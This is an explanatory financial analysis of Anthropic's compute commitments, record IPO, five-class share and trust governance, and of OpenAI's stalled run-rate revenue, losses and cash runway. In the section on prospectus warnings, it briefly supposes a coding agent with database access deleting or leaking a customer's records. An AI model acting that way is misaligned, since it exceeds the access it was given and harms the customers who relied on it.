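| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | about $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic has committed to spend $69.8 billion on computing in the year to September 2027, and has about $10.4 billion in contracted revenue for the same period. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion. If sales stopped growing, its revenue for the year would fall $2 billion short of its computing commitments, before staff costs.

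The years from late 2027 to 2030 are the hardest. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year, it bought no compute beyond its commitments, and its other costs stayed at the third-quarter level without the donation charge, about $22.6 billion a year:

- shortfall to September 2027: $69.8 billion + $22.6 billion − $67.8 billion = $24.6 billion
- shortfall to September 2028: $116 billion + $22.6 billion − $67.8 billion = about $71 billion
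- total after two years: about $95 billion

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In this example, that money would run out in the spring of 2029, with most of its commitments still unpaid. Anthropic would get into trouble if its revenue stopped growing early, even if it didn't fall.

Anthropic would need revenue of about $139 billion a year, roughly twice the third-quarter rate, to cover $116 billion of compute and $22.6 billion of other costs. It would reach that level in two quarters if revenue kept growing at 47 per cent a quarter, or in about four at 20 per cent. Its other costs would also rise, so it would need more than $139 billion, but it has until late 2027 to get there.

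Some of the commitments may never take effect. About $213.8 billion of the total carries termination rights or depends on conditions, such as a partner securing financing, finishing a building or getting regulatory approval, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (2026). But such conditions mostly release Anthropic if a partner fails to deliver, and nothing suggests that weak demand for Claude would release it. If a partner fails, Anthropic may have to go back to renting at short notice.

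### Can Anthropic afford the contracts?

Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure rose from 58 cents in the first nine months of 2025 to $1.77 in the same months of 2026. The figure peaked at $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to $1.72 in the third, when short-term rentals pushed up costs.

This is not a profit margin, because the spending includes training new models as well as answering customers. Herrera and Kahn reported that serving tokens to customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half, about 27 per cent of all compute and infrastructure spending. They also wrote that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research in those months, which can't be right, because the total for all purposes was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget.

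The low cost of serving customers means existing models are very profitable and research uses most of the computers. In a downturn, Anthropic could train fewer models and use the capacity to serve customers more cheaply. But it couldn't return the computers, and a company that trains less may soon have a worse model than its rivals.

Reporting revenue gross also raises the ratio of revenue to compute spending. If this inflated third-quarter revenue by the proportion that OpenAI's Dresser claimed in April, Anthropic kept about $1.26 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Dresser works for a competitor and the true adjustment may be smaller, but some adjustment is necessary.

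Anthropic's second defence is its cash. The company reported liquidity of $146.6 billion on 30 September, including an unused credit line of $14.8 billion. Without the credit line or any revenue, it could still pay nearly two years of commitments at the 2026–27 rate. The total excludes money from the IPO, in which the company and some existing shareholders sold stock at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had spent very little of its investors' money. But most of the large contracts had not yet begun, and all of its liquidity would cover only 16 per cent of the $895 billion.

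New long-term capacity should lower the cost of each unit of compute. Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace expensive short-term rentals as it comes into service. The third-quarter loss came from ordering too few computers in advance, and Anthropic has responded by ordering many more. Its margins should improve if demand grows as it expects, but some of those computers will sit idle if demand falls short.

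Anthropic also offers customers lower token prices in return for non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. For example, a customer that spends $10 million a year might accept a three-year minimum of $8 million a year for a 15 per cent discount. Anthropic would add $24 million to its contracted revenue, but the same usage would bring in $8.5 million a year instead of $10 million.

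So far the contracts have grown more slowly than sales. Remaining performance obligations rose by 28 per cent in the third quarter, from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion, while revenue rose by 47 per cent. These obligations therefore fell from 93 per cent of a quarter's revenue in June to 81 per cent in September.

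## Anthropic's share sale and who controls the company, November and December 2026

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, sixteen days after reporting its third-quarter loss. It set the price at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*. Trading on Nasdaq began on 19 November.

### A record sale, partly to Anthropic's own suppliers

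The basic offering was 980 million shares, worth $81.3 billion. The banks used their full option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock, and Anthropic received the rest, before fees.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compared the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Both figures exclude the banks' extra shares. The $85 billion given earlier for SpaceX includes them, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's $81.3 billion. Anthropic's IPO was 8 to 10 per cent larger whether or not the extra shares are counted, but SpaceX listed at a higher valuation, $1.77 trillion against about $1.5 trillion.

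Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of the shares, supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic financing to help it pay the rent.

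Nearly half of this private money came under earlier agreements. Google had already agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, and its $10 billion purchase used up half of that. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that total. Anthropic therefore got $12.5 billion sooner and gave up the same amount of later financing. The remaining $13.5 billion was new, but much of it may return to the same companies as payment for chips and computing capacity.

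Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. In the no-growth example given earlier, its cash ran out in the spring of 2029. With the new money, its cash would last until late 2030.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that strong demand had driven the price well beyond expectations, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A company and its banks choose their own price range, so pricing shares above it is modest evidence of demand. The $1.5 trillion valuation was also below the $2 trillion expected earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

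### What each share price implies

The first trade was at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offering price. The shares closed that day at about $97, 17 per cent above the offering price, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The next day they closed at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), or $88.91, according to Zinner. Within a week they had fallen below $83, Terrats wrote in Fortune, but by 4 December Fortune put them about 45 per cent above that price, at around $120. Someone who bought at the first trade was down a fifth at the second day's close and up about 8 per cent two weeks later.

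The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning that it includes shares Anthropic has not yet issued, such as those it owes to employees. At $83 a share, it implies about 18 billion shares. Only about 13.4 billion existed after the sale, and these were worth $1.1 trillion. The table divides both values by $67.8 billion, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

| | Share price | Value of 18 billion shares | Multiple of revenue | Value of 13.4 billion shares | Multiple of revenue |
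|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price | $83 | $1.5 trillion | 22 | $1.1 trillion | 16 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | 30 | $1.5 trillion | 22 |
| First day's close | about $97 | $1.7 trillion | 26 | $1.3 trillion | 19 |
| Second day's close | $88.30 | $1.6 trillion | 23 | $1.2 trillion | 17 |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion | 32 | $1.6 trillion | 24 |

The larger share count is safer for a buyer to use, because employees will probably receive most of the shares they are owed. The choice of revenue figure matters even more. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth 42 times its revenue for the twelve months to September, but 19 times its run rate at the end of October.

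The IPO buyers paid a slightly lower multiple than private investors had in May, when the price was 21 times the run rate reported at the time. That is reasonable for a company whose growth had slowed. By 4 December the multiple had risen to 27, although Anthropic had published no new accounts. OpenAI now has to explain its own price relative to that multiple, as Lise Buyer had predicted for whichever company listed second.

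### More shares come onto the market from December

Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages. MarketWatch took the dates and the maximum numbers from the prospectus.

| Date | Additional shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 315 million |
| 15 December | 303 million |
| 5 January | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

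The first group of shares belonged to current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. By 2 February the number of shares available to trade could reach 2.75 billion, up from the 1.127 billion sold in the IPO. Fund manager Michael Kramer argued in the MarketWatch article that so much new supply could push the price down over the coming year.

The rise to $120 doesn't refute that argument, because it came before the first release in December. But the dates are public, so investors can allow for them in advance, and holders who expect the shares to rise may keep theirs. Releasing 303 million shares at a time also puts less selling pressure on the price than ending the whole lock-up after 180 days, when every holder could sell at once.

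### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes on its first pages. Most companies that want to keep control after an IPO create two.

| Class | Holder | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
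| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on a few matters |

The general vote covers most questions that come before shareholders and fills three of the seven board seats. The founders' single Class F share outvotes all Class A shares combined, however many Anthropic issues. The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, so any four control the share, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not in the group.

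If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Because the power does not depend on how much stock a founder owns, a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep an equal say.

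The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together these shares make up about 22 per cent of the class and carry another 11 per cent of the general vote. The founders can therefore cast about 61 per cent of the votes while owning about 13 per cent of the existing shares. All the shares sold in the IPO carry about 7 per cent of the votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose the other four directors. Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth place was vacant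 when Anthropic filed. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

The trust's power over the company is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to a model's release, they could advise against it. To stop it, they would have to appoint directors willing to overrule the executives, and the model could be released before they did so.

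The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. In October it had filled only three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The charter in force before the IPO let the chief executive break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote if the board split three to three.

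### What an outside shareholder can change

Investors who buy Class A shares can't elect or remove a director, or force or block a merger, against the founders' wishes. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that these holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors.

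Amazon and Google have no general votes either, although they own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock. If they sell their Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares normally become Class A and gain a vote. But the 49.9 per cent limit would still apply, so the sale would only divide the same minority of votes among more shares.

Outside votes would count in two situations. If the founders were deadlocked, the Class A holders would in effect decide the question, and the founders would hold about a fifth of that class. If enough founders left, the Class F share would disappear and Class A holders would elect three directors themselves, while the trust would still choose the other four.

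Besides bringing the claims for misleading statements described earlier, shareholders can sue over how directors weigh competing interests. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of a listed company's stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price, can sue directors directly for failing to do so. Such a suit is hard to win because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have approved it. Customers and members of the public can't bring one.

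For most investors, the only practical response to a decision they dislike is to sell. This lack of control may not affect their returns much. Lichtenberg cited research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after an IPO, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the companies that can impose multiple share classes may be the ones investors want most, and few of them had a trust choosing most of the board for a purpose other than profit.

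### Who can overrule the trust

One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that when the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that the founders and employees together "can overrule" the trust. Without control of that seat, the trust would have only three of the board's seven directors, a minority.

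Investors may have a more drastic check. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that argued that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The paper was written before the IPO changed the voting rules. The charter that loops examined in October contained no such power, and converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Any power to terminate the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

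Shareholders lack important information about who, if anyone, can dissolve the trust. If investors still can, and the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards the required majority, the trust has much less power than its four board seats would otherwise give it. If nobody can, four trustees who choose their own successors will control most of the board indefinitely.

### A delayed model and a pause in releases

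On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improved security and its work on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

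The training delay should cost little by itself. If the next model would raise revenue by 10 per cent of the third-quarter level, or $1.7 billion a quarter, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion, less than 5 per cent of one quarter's revenue. Some of the computers meant for training could serve customers in the meantime, which would reduce Anthropic's need for expensive short-term rentals.

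The pause in releases could cost far more, because Amodei gave no end date. Customers can keep using Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and the other models on sale, so existing revenue doesn't stop. But many customers could leave within weeks if OpenAI released a better model. If disappointing models caused most of the third-quarter slowdown, as Mowshowitz believes, falling behind for even a few months would quickly hurt sales.

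A six-week delay costs more than Anthropic had prepared investors for. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did, and the delay goes a little beyond that. It is also short, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

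### What the prospectus warns about

In the S-1, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", unusual language for a company selling shares. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic played down the danger. He wrote that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary problem, and understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Leaving out a serious risk could expose Anthropic to lawsuits, but promising to give up profits could put off investors.

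Misalignment is a commercial risk for investors even when the harm falls well short of catastrophe. A business that gives a coding agent access to its databases relies on the agent to stay within its instructions. If the agent deletes or leaks records, the customer may withdraw that access, and usage falls even if the customer keeps its subscription. A serious incident could also lead customers who weren't harmed to withdraw access.

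The warnings about faster AI research are harder to separate from the business plan, because Anthropic's growth depends on taking the risk they describe. Investors therefore can't expect the company to avoid it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop" by having its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Success would make each new model cheaper and quicker to develop, but it would also leave people less time to find faults in one model before it helped build the next, the problem the 14-day wait is meant to address.

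Governments can also interrupt sales directly, as the US government did in June when it ordered the suspension of Fable and Mythos. The company's dispute with the Pentagon had already shown that it could lose a customer over a safety policy.

### The Pentagon dispute in court

The Pentagon gave Anthropic the supply chain label in February, after their dispute over military use of Claude. The label threatened Anthropic's direct sales to the military, and it meant that defence contractors might also have to stop using Claude in their government work.

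On 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to AllMind. The ruling may not have ended the dispute. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth had acted under two supply chain laws, and a judgment on one would not necessarily settle the other. The government could also appeal.

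Anthropic kept growing despite being designated a risk. A court victory doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy from the company, though. Future administrations can choose other suppliers without calling Anthropic a risk, and those decisions would be much harder to challenge.

### Will listing weaken Anthropic's safety commitments?

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argued that pressure to deliver profits will test the company's commitment to put humanity's benefit first. The usual form of that pressure can't work at Anthropic, because an activist fund can't replace the board, a rival can't buy control on the open market, and directors sued by a shareholder over a costly safety measure can cite their legal duty to consider more than profit.

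But a falling share price can still influence the people who control the votes. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, so it needs investors who will buy more stock if its revenue falls short. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

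The people with the votes also have money at stake. Each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price but would still leave each with about $4 billion. Employees, who can settle a dispute over the trust's designated director, often hold shares too. Only the trustees are supposed to be free of this conflict of interest, and they are the least involved in daily decisions.

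Suppliers are another source of pressure. Zinner noted that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He found no sign that a supplier had used these terms to influence the company. Still, fixed computing bills give Anthropic a stronger reason to release models on time than complaints from shareholders who have no power to remove anyone.

Anthropic would have faced most of these pressures as a private company too. It signed many of its computing contracts before the IPO, and private investors also expect a return. The sale eased the pressure for a while by raising $117 billion from investors who can't demand a change of strategy. Anthropic kept its unusual structure and still sold its shares above the planned price range, although some observers had expected the structure to delay the IPO or reduce the valuation.

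The structure protects safety decisions the founders want to make, but it doesn't ensure that they will want to make them. If the founders preferred to release a risky model, outside shareholders could not stop them, and the trust would have to act through its directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and his view is supported by the fact that none of the four trustees built a career in AI safety. They may be well qualified to notice a conflict of interest but less qualified to judge whether a model is safe.

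November's decisions suggest that the founders are still willing to accept some disadvantage to the company. Four days after Amodei announced the decisions, Anthropic's shares were trading well above the offering price, so investors did not punish the company severely, though many other things can move a share price in four days. If the release pause lasts into 2027, it will test the founders' willingness more than the training delay, because OpenAI does not have to wait for Anthropic's filters.

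## OpenAI's business sales from August to December 2026

OpenAI's sales recovered in the summer. On 19 August, at the meeting where Friar told staff the company would list in 2027, her slides showed that run-rate revenue had risen 35 per cent since the start of July. The enterprise run rate had risen 50 per cent, according to The Next Web, and Codex had 20 million weekly users, four times as many as in early June.

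Parekh, citing the *Financial Times*, credited the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI had released in July and priced well below Anthropic's Fable 5. Because the models were cheaper, customers' usage probably grew even faster than OpenAI's revenue.

### Brockman takes over the commercial side

The executives who had run OpenAI's sales were leaving as sales recovered. Simo, who had ordered the shift to business customers in March, went on medical leave in April and stepped down in July. In August, Lightcap announced that he was leaving to start something new. Dresser left two days later, after eight months as chief revenue officer. OpenAI had also lost its chief technology officer for business applications in April.

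Brockman took on much of their work, including product development and its "superapp" when Simo went on leave. A later reorganisation gave him the "scaling" division, which covers nearly all of OpenAI's commercial operations. Altman is still chief executive, but Parekh, drawing on The Verge, described Brockman as running the company day to day and answering only to Altman.

CNBC reported that some of OpenAI's backers worried about instability. Brockman told the channel that the turnover was not "actually that atypical". Parekh saw the departures as an ordinary cleanup before an IPO, removing layers of management and some high salaries, though he found it unusual for so many people to leave in so short a time.

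It is too early to tell from sales figures whether the departures hurt OpenAI's business. The enterprise run rate grew by another third between Friar's meeting and the end of September, so the departures did no immediate damage. But large companies often take months to agree a contract, and Dresser's team may have started many of the deals that closed in September. Any harm to sales from losing her would have appeared later in the autumn.

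### What Brockman said in Napa

At the *Wall Street Journal* conference in Napa on 4 November, Brockman called the first half of the year "pretty rough" (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). He said that businesses now supplied most of OpenAI's revenue, that annualised revenue had risen 70 per cent in the third quarter and that the enterprise business had doubled.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that he replied "I think so" when asked whether OpenAI could be ready to go public in 2027, but gave no date. His answer was more cautious than Friar's statement in August that OpenAI "will be" public in 2027, since a company that is ready to list can still choose to wait.

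Kitson called Codex a key driver of growth and reported that Brockman wants to combine it with ChatGPT in a single system that can carry out tasks by itself. Simo had announced the same plan in March.

Most of the statements about Anthropic in the coverage came from reporters. Reuters mentioned as background that Anthropic might list by the end of the year. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) carried a version of the Reuters story with a summary that attributed this prediction to Brockman, but the article itself did not. In ifeng's version, Brockman also said OpenAI had stepped up its business sales to compete with Anthropic, while EconoTimes, which also retold the story, attributed this to Reuters' own reporting. A reporter at Yicai (2026) judged that OpenAI had trailed Anthropic in the first half of the year.

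Brockman's claim about the source of OpenAI's revenue also repeated what Friar had told investors in mid-August, that enterprise revenue was bigger than consumer revenue. That would put OpenAI about four months ahead of the target Dresser had set in April.

### The third quarter

OpenAI reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion to investors on a call on 10 November, up nearly 50 per cent from the second quarter, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Revenue was almost three times what it was a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

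The *Journal* saw documents on the results, which *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) is the source for the third-quarter operating loss.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
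| Adjusted operating loss | about $7 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.22 | $1.50 | $1.09 |
| Operating loss | $9.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $13.5 billion |

OpenAI lost more in total in the third quarter but less per dollar of revenue. Its adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. In percentage terms, revenue grew twice as fast as costs. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even on the adjusted measure after four more quarters.

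The run-rate figures for the summer are consistent with these results. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion of annualised revenue. If that was 70 per cent more than at the end of June, the June figure was about $29 billion. Adding 35 per cent to the June figure gives about $40 billion for August, as CNBC reported at the time. A run rate that rose evenly from $29 billion to $50 billion would produce $9.9 billion of revenue for the quarter, almost exactly what OpenAI reported.

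The same figures roughly show how much businesses were paying. If businesses supplied half of OpenAI's revenue when Friar spoke in August, their share must have been about 45 per cent at the end of June, because their spending grew faster than the rest of its revenue.

| Run-rate revenue | End of June | Mid-August | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $13 billion | $20 billion | $26 billion |
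| Everything else | $16 billion | $20 billion | $24 billion |
| Total | $29 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |

On this estimate, businesses accounted for nearly two thirds of the increase. Revenue from consumers and advertising also grew by about 45 per cent in three months, so Codex and large corporate accounts were far from the only sources of the recovery.

### The run rate stops rising

On 3 December the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20 per cent below the company's plan, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

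The size of the shortfall matches a forecast that Yicai reported in October, in which OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. To get from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months, OpenAI had to grow by about 12 per cent a month, which would have taken it to almost $63 billion by the end of November. It was about 20 per cent short of that, and would now have to grow by 40 per cent in December alone to reach $70 billion on time. Blake wrote that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been near $70 billion in September and was later revised to $50 billion, but Blake seems to have confused the forecast with the actual figure.

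Even if OpenAI's run rate stayed flat at $50 billion a year, its revenue would reach $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25 per cent more than in the third, because the run rate was still rising for most of the third. Revenue for 2026 would then be about $35 billion, above the $30 billion OpenAI had aimed for at the start of the year. Quarterly revenue would stop growing in early 2027. The flat run rate would also hold back the improvement in losses. If adjusted costs rose 24 per cent again, as they did in the third quarter, OpenAI would lose about as much on each dollar of revenue as before.

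The reliability of a run rate over two months depends on how OpenAI calculates it. Landymore reported that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage, based on recent data. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune. If it based the projection on the last week of November, Thanksgiving may have lowered the result, since many American developers were on holiday. That could explain some of the roughly $12 billion by which OpenAI missed its plan, but hardly all of it.

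### How much of this was GPT-6.2's fault?

The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Several early testers disliked it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). One wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and did not recommend it over Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, although he was very impressed by its ability to operate a computer.

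A few testers' opinions are weak evidence about thousands of companies. OpenAI also didn't launch GPT-6.2 until mid-November, so the model was on sale for only about two of the nine weeks in which the run rate was flat, and it can't explain why sales didn't grow in October. It may still explain much of the gap between OpenAI's results and its plan, if managers had expected the new model to raise sales in November as GPT-5.6 had in July.

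Forlini also mentioned two newer competitors, Google's Neon and Amazon's Ergo. Neon came out in late November and Ergo in the first days of December, so they explain almost nothing about these results, though they are a threat to OpenAI's next ones. Opus 5.5 is a better explanation, since Anthropic had already described the model and its lower cost per task in its October prospectus.

Price cuts probably played a part too. Bloomberg listed "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery in the summer, but November's cut in the price of Astra may have had the opposite effect. Landymore wrote that insiders attributed the plateau to customers not increasing their spending. Those customers may have been using more tokens at lower prices, or the same number as before, and only usage figures could show which explanation is right.

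### OpenAI's reply

In its statements to reporters, OpenAI did not dispute the figures. It told Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that it was becoming an "increasingly diversified business". It also pointed to Daybreak, its programme of cybersecurity products.

The doubling happened between July and September, so it doesn't contradict the report of a plateau in October and November. OpenAI gave no figures for advertising or cybersecurity. If both were growing while total income stayed the same, investors would want to know whether they are still too small to noticeably change the total or whether income from subscriptions and the API fell.

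In a memo to staff on 3 December, the day of the *Journal*'s report, Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's most important measure, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin. This measure counts money as worth less the later it arrives. At a hypothetical discount rate of 50 per cent a year, a project that brings in $100 million would count as $82 million if the money arrived after six months, but $44 million if it arrived after two years. The later project would have to earn nearly twice as much to rank equally.

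He told staff to plan for the next six months because "two years is an eternity in AI", and to stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". The 20 million Codex users on Friar's slides were one such metric. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are another, although OpenAI still wants more of them. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing and cost OpenAI money to serve, and advertising is the obvious way to earn revenue from them.

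Brockman gave the IPO as a reason for the change, writing that a public company faces "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". He exempted a few long-term projects, including drug development and research on reasoning models. The new measure should help OpenAI reach its sales targets, but it could also encourage managers to bring in revenue quickly through discounts that weaken margins. OpenAI was losing $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, so it needed profitable sales more than quick revenue.

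### A smaller funding round

In early November OpenAI was trying to raise around $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and other existing investors were in talks to take part, according to a Reuters report cited by Kitson. OpenAI wanted to finish raising the money before Anthropic went public, and to have a reserve in case its own IPO slipped beyond 2027. Neither Friar nor Brockman had mentioned that possibility in their remarks on timing.

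By 10 November OpenAI had completed the first part of its funding round, raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic listed nine days later, while OpenAI's round was still open. In early December the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering both the amount and the valuation. If the $11 billion counts towards the $20 billion, OpenAI still needed $9 billion.

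The reason for the $9 billion shortfall matters more than the money itself, which would keep OpenAI going for about two months at the roughly $4.6 billion a month it has burned since April. The plateau raised the price investors were being asked to pay relative to revenue. A valuation of $1.25 trillion was 20 times annualised revenue at the run rate OpenAI had planned for November, but it is 25 times at the actual run rate. Investors who had been willing to pay 20 times would now value the company at $1 trillion, the lowest price Altman was willing to accept for an IPO in June.

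### How long the cash lasts

The Information reported in December that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from forecasts of $25 billion in February and $27 billion in July. The company burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the December forecast implies more than $41 billion over the other nine months.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion "on its balance sheet". The phrase is vague, since a balance sheet also lists buildings, equipment and stakes in other companies. The cash reported so far does not add up to $130 billion, even on generous assumptions:

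- cash and securities at the end of March: $73 billion
- plus the most that SoftBank and Nvidia could still have owed from the March round: $60 billion
- plus the first part of the new round: $11 billion
- less cash burned from April to November: about $37 billion
- less shares bought from employees: $7 billion
- cash at the end of November: at most about $100 billion

OpenAI may have borrowed the other $30 billion, or the figure may include assets that it can't spend. A payment of Amazon's remaining $35 billion would also explain the difference, but neither company has announced one.

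The table shows the month in which OpenAI would run out of cash if it had either $130 billion or $100 billion at the end of November. It assumes that OpenAI burns $4.6 billion in December, raises no more money and then keeps to the same yearly rate.

| Cash burned per year from January 2027 | Starting with $130 billion | Starting with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $55 billion (the average rate since April 2026) | April 2029 | September 2028 |
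| $63 billion (the forecast for 2027 that Rolfes cited in July) | December 2028 | July 2028 |
| $105 billion (if OpenAI exceeds that forecast by as much as it did in 2026) | March 2028 | November 2027 |

The middle row is the most natural starting point, but the true rate is probably higher because OpenAI made that forecast before raising its estimate for 2026 by two thirds. Even in the worst case, OpenAI would have cash until late 2027.

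OpenAI's computing contracts are the main reason to take the bottom row seriously. OpenAI puts them at about $600 billion, or $120 billion a year if spread evenly over the five years from 2026. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, the shortfall would be $70 billion a year before salaries, and $130 billion would cover less than two years of that shortfall. The actual payments will start lower and rise later, which would make the shortfall smaller in 2027 and larger in the following years. The bills may be smaller if, as Munster argued in the spring, the contracts depend on OpenAI's growth.

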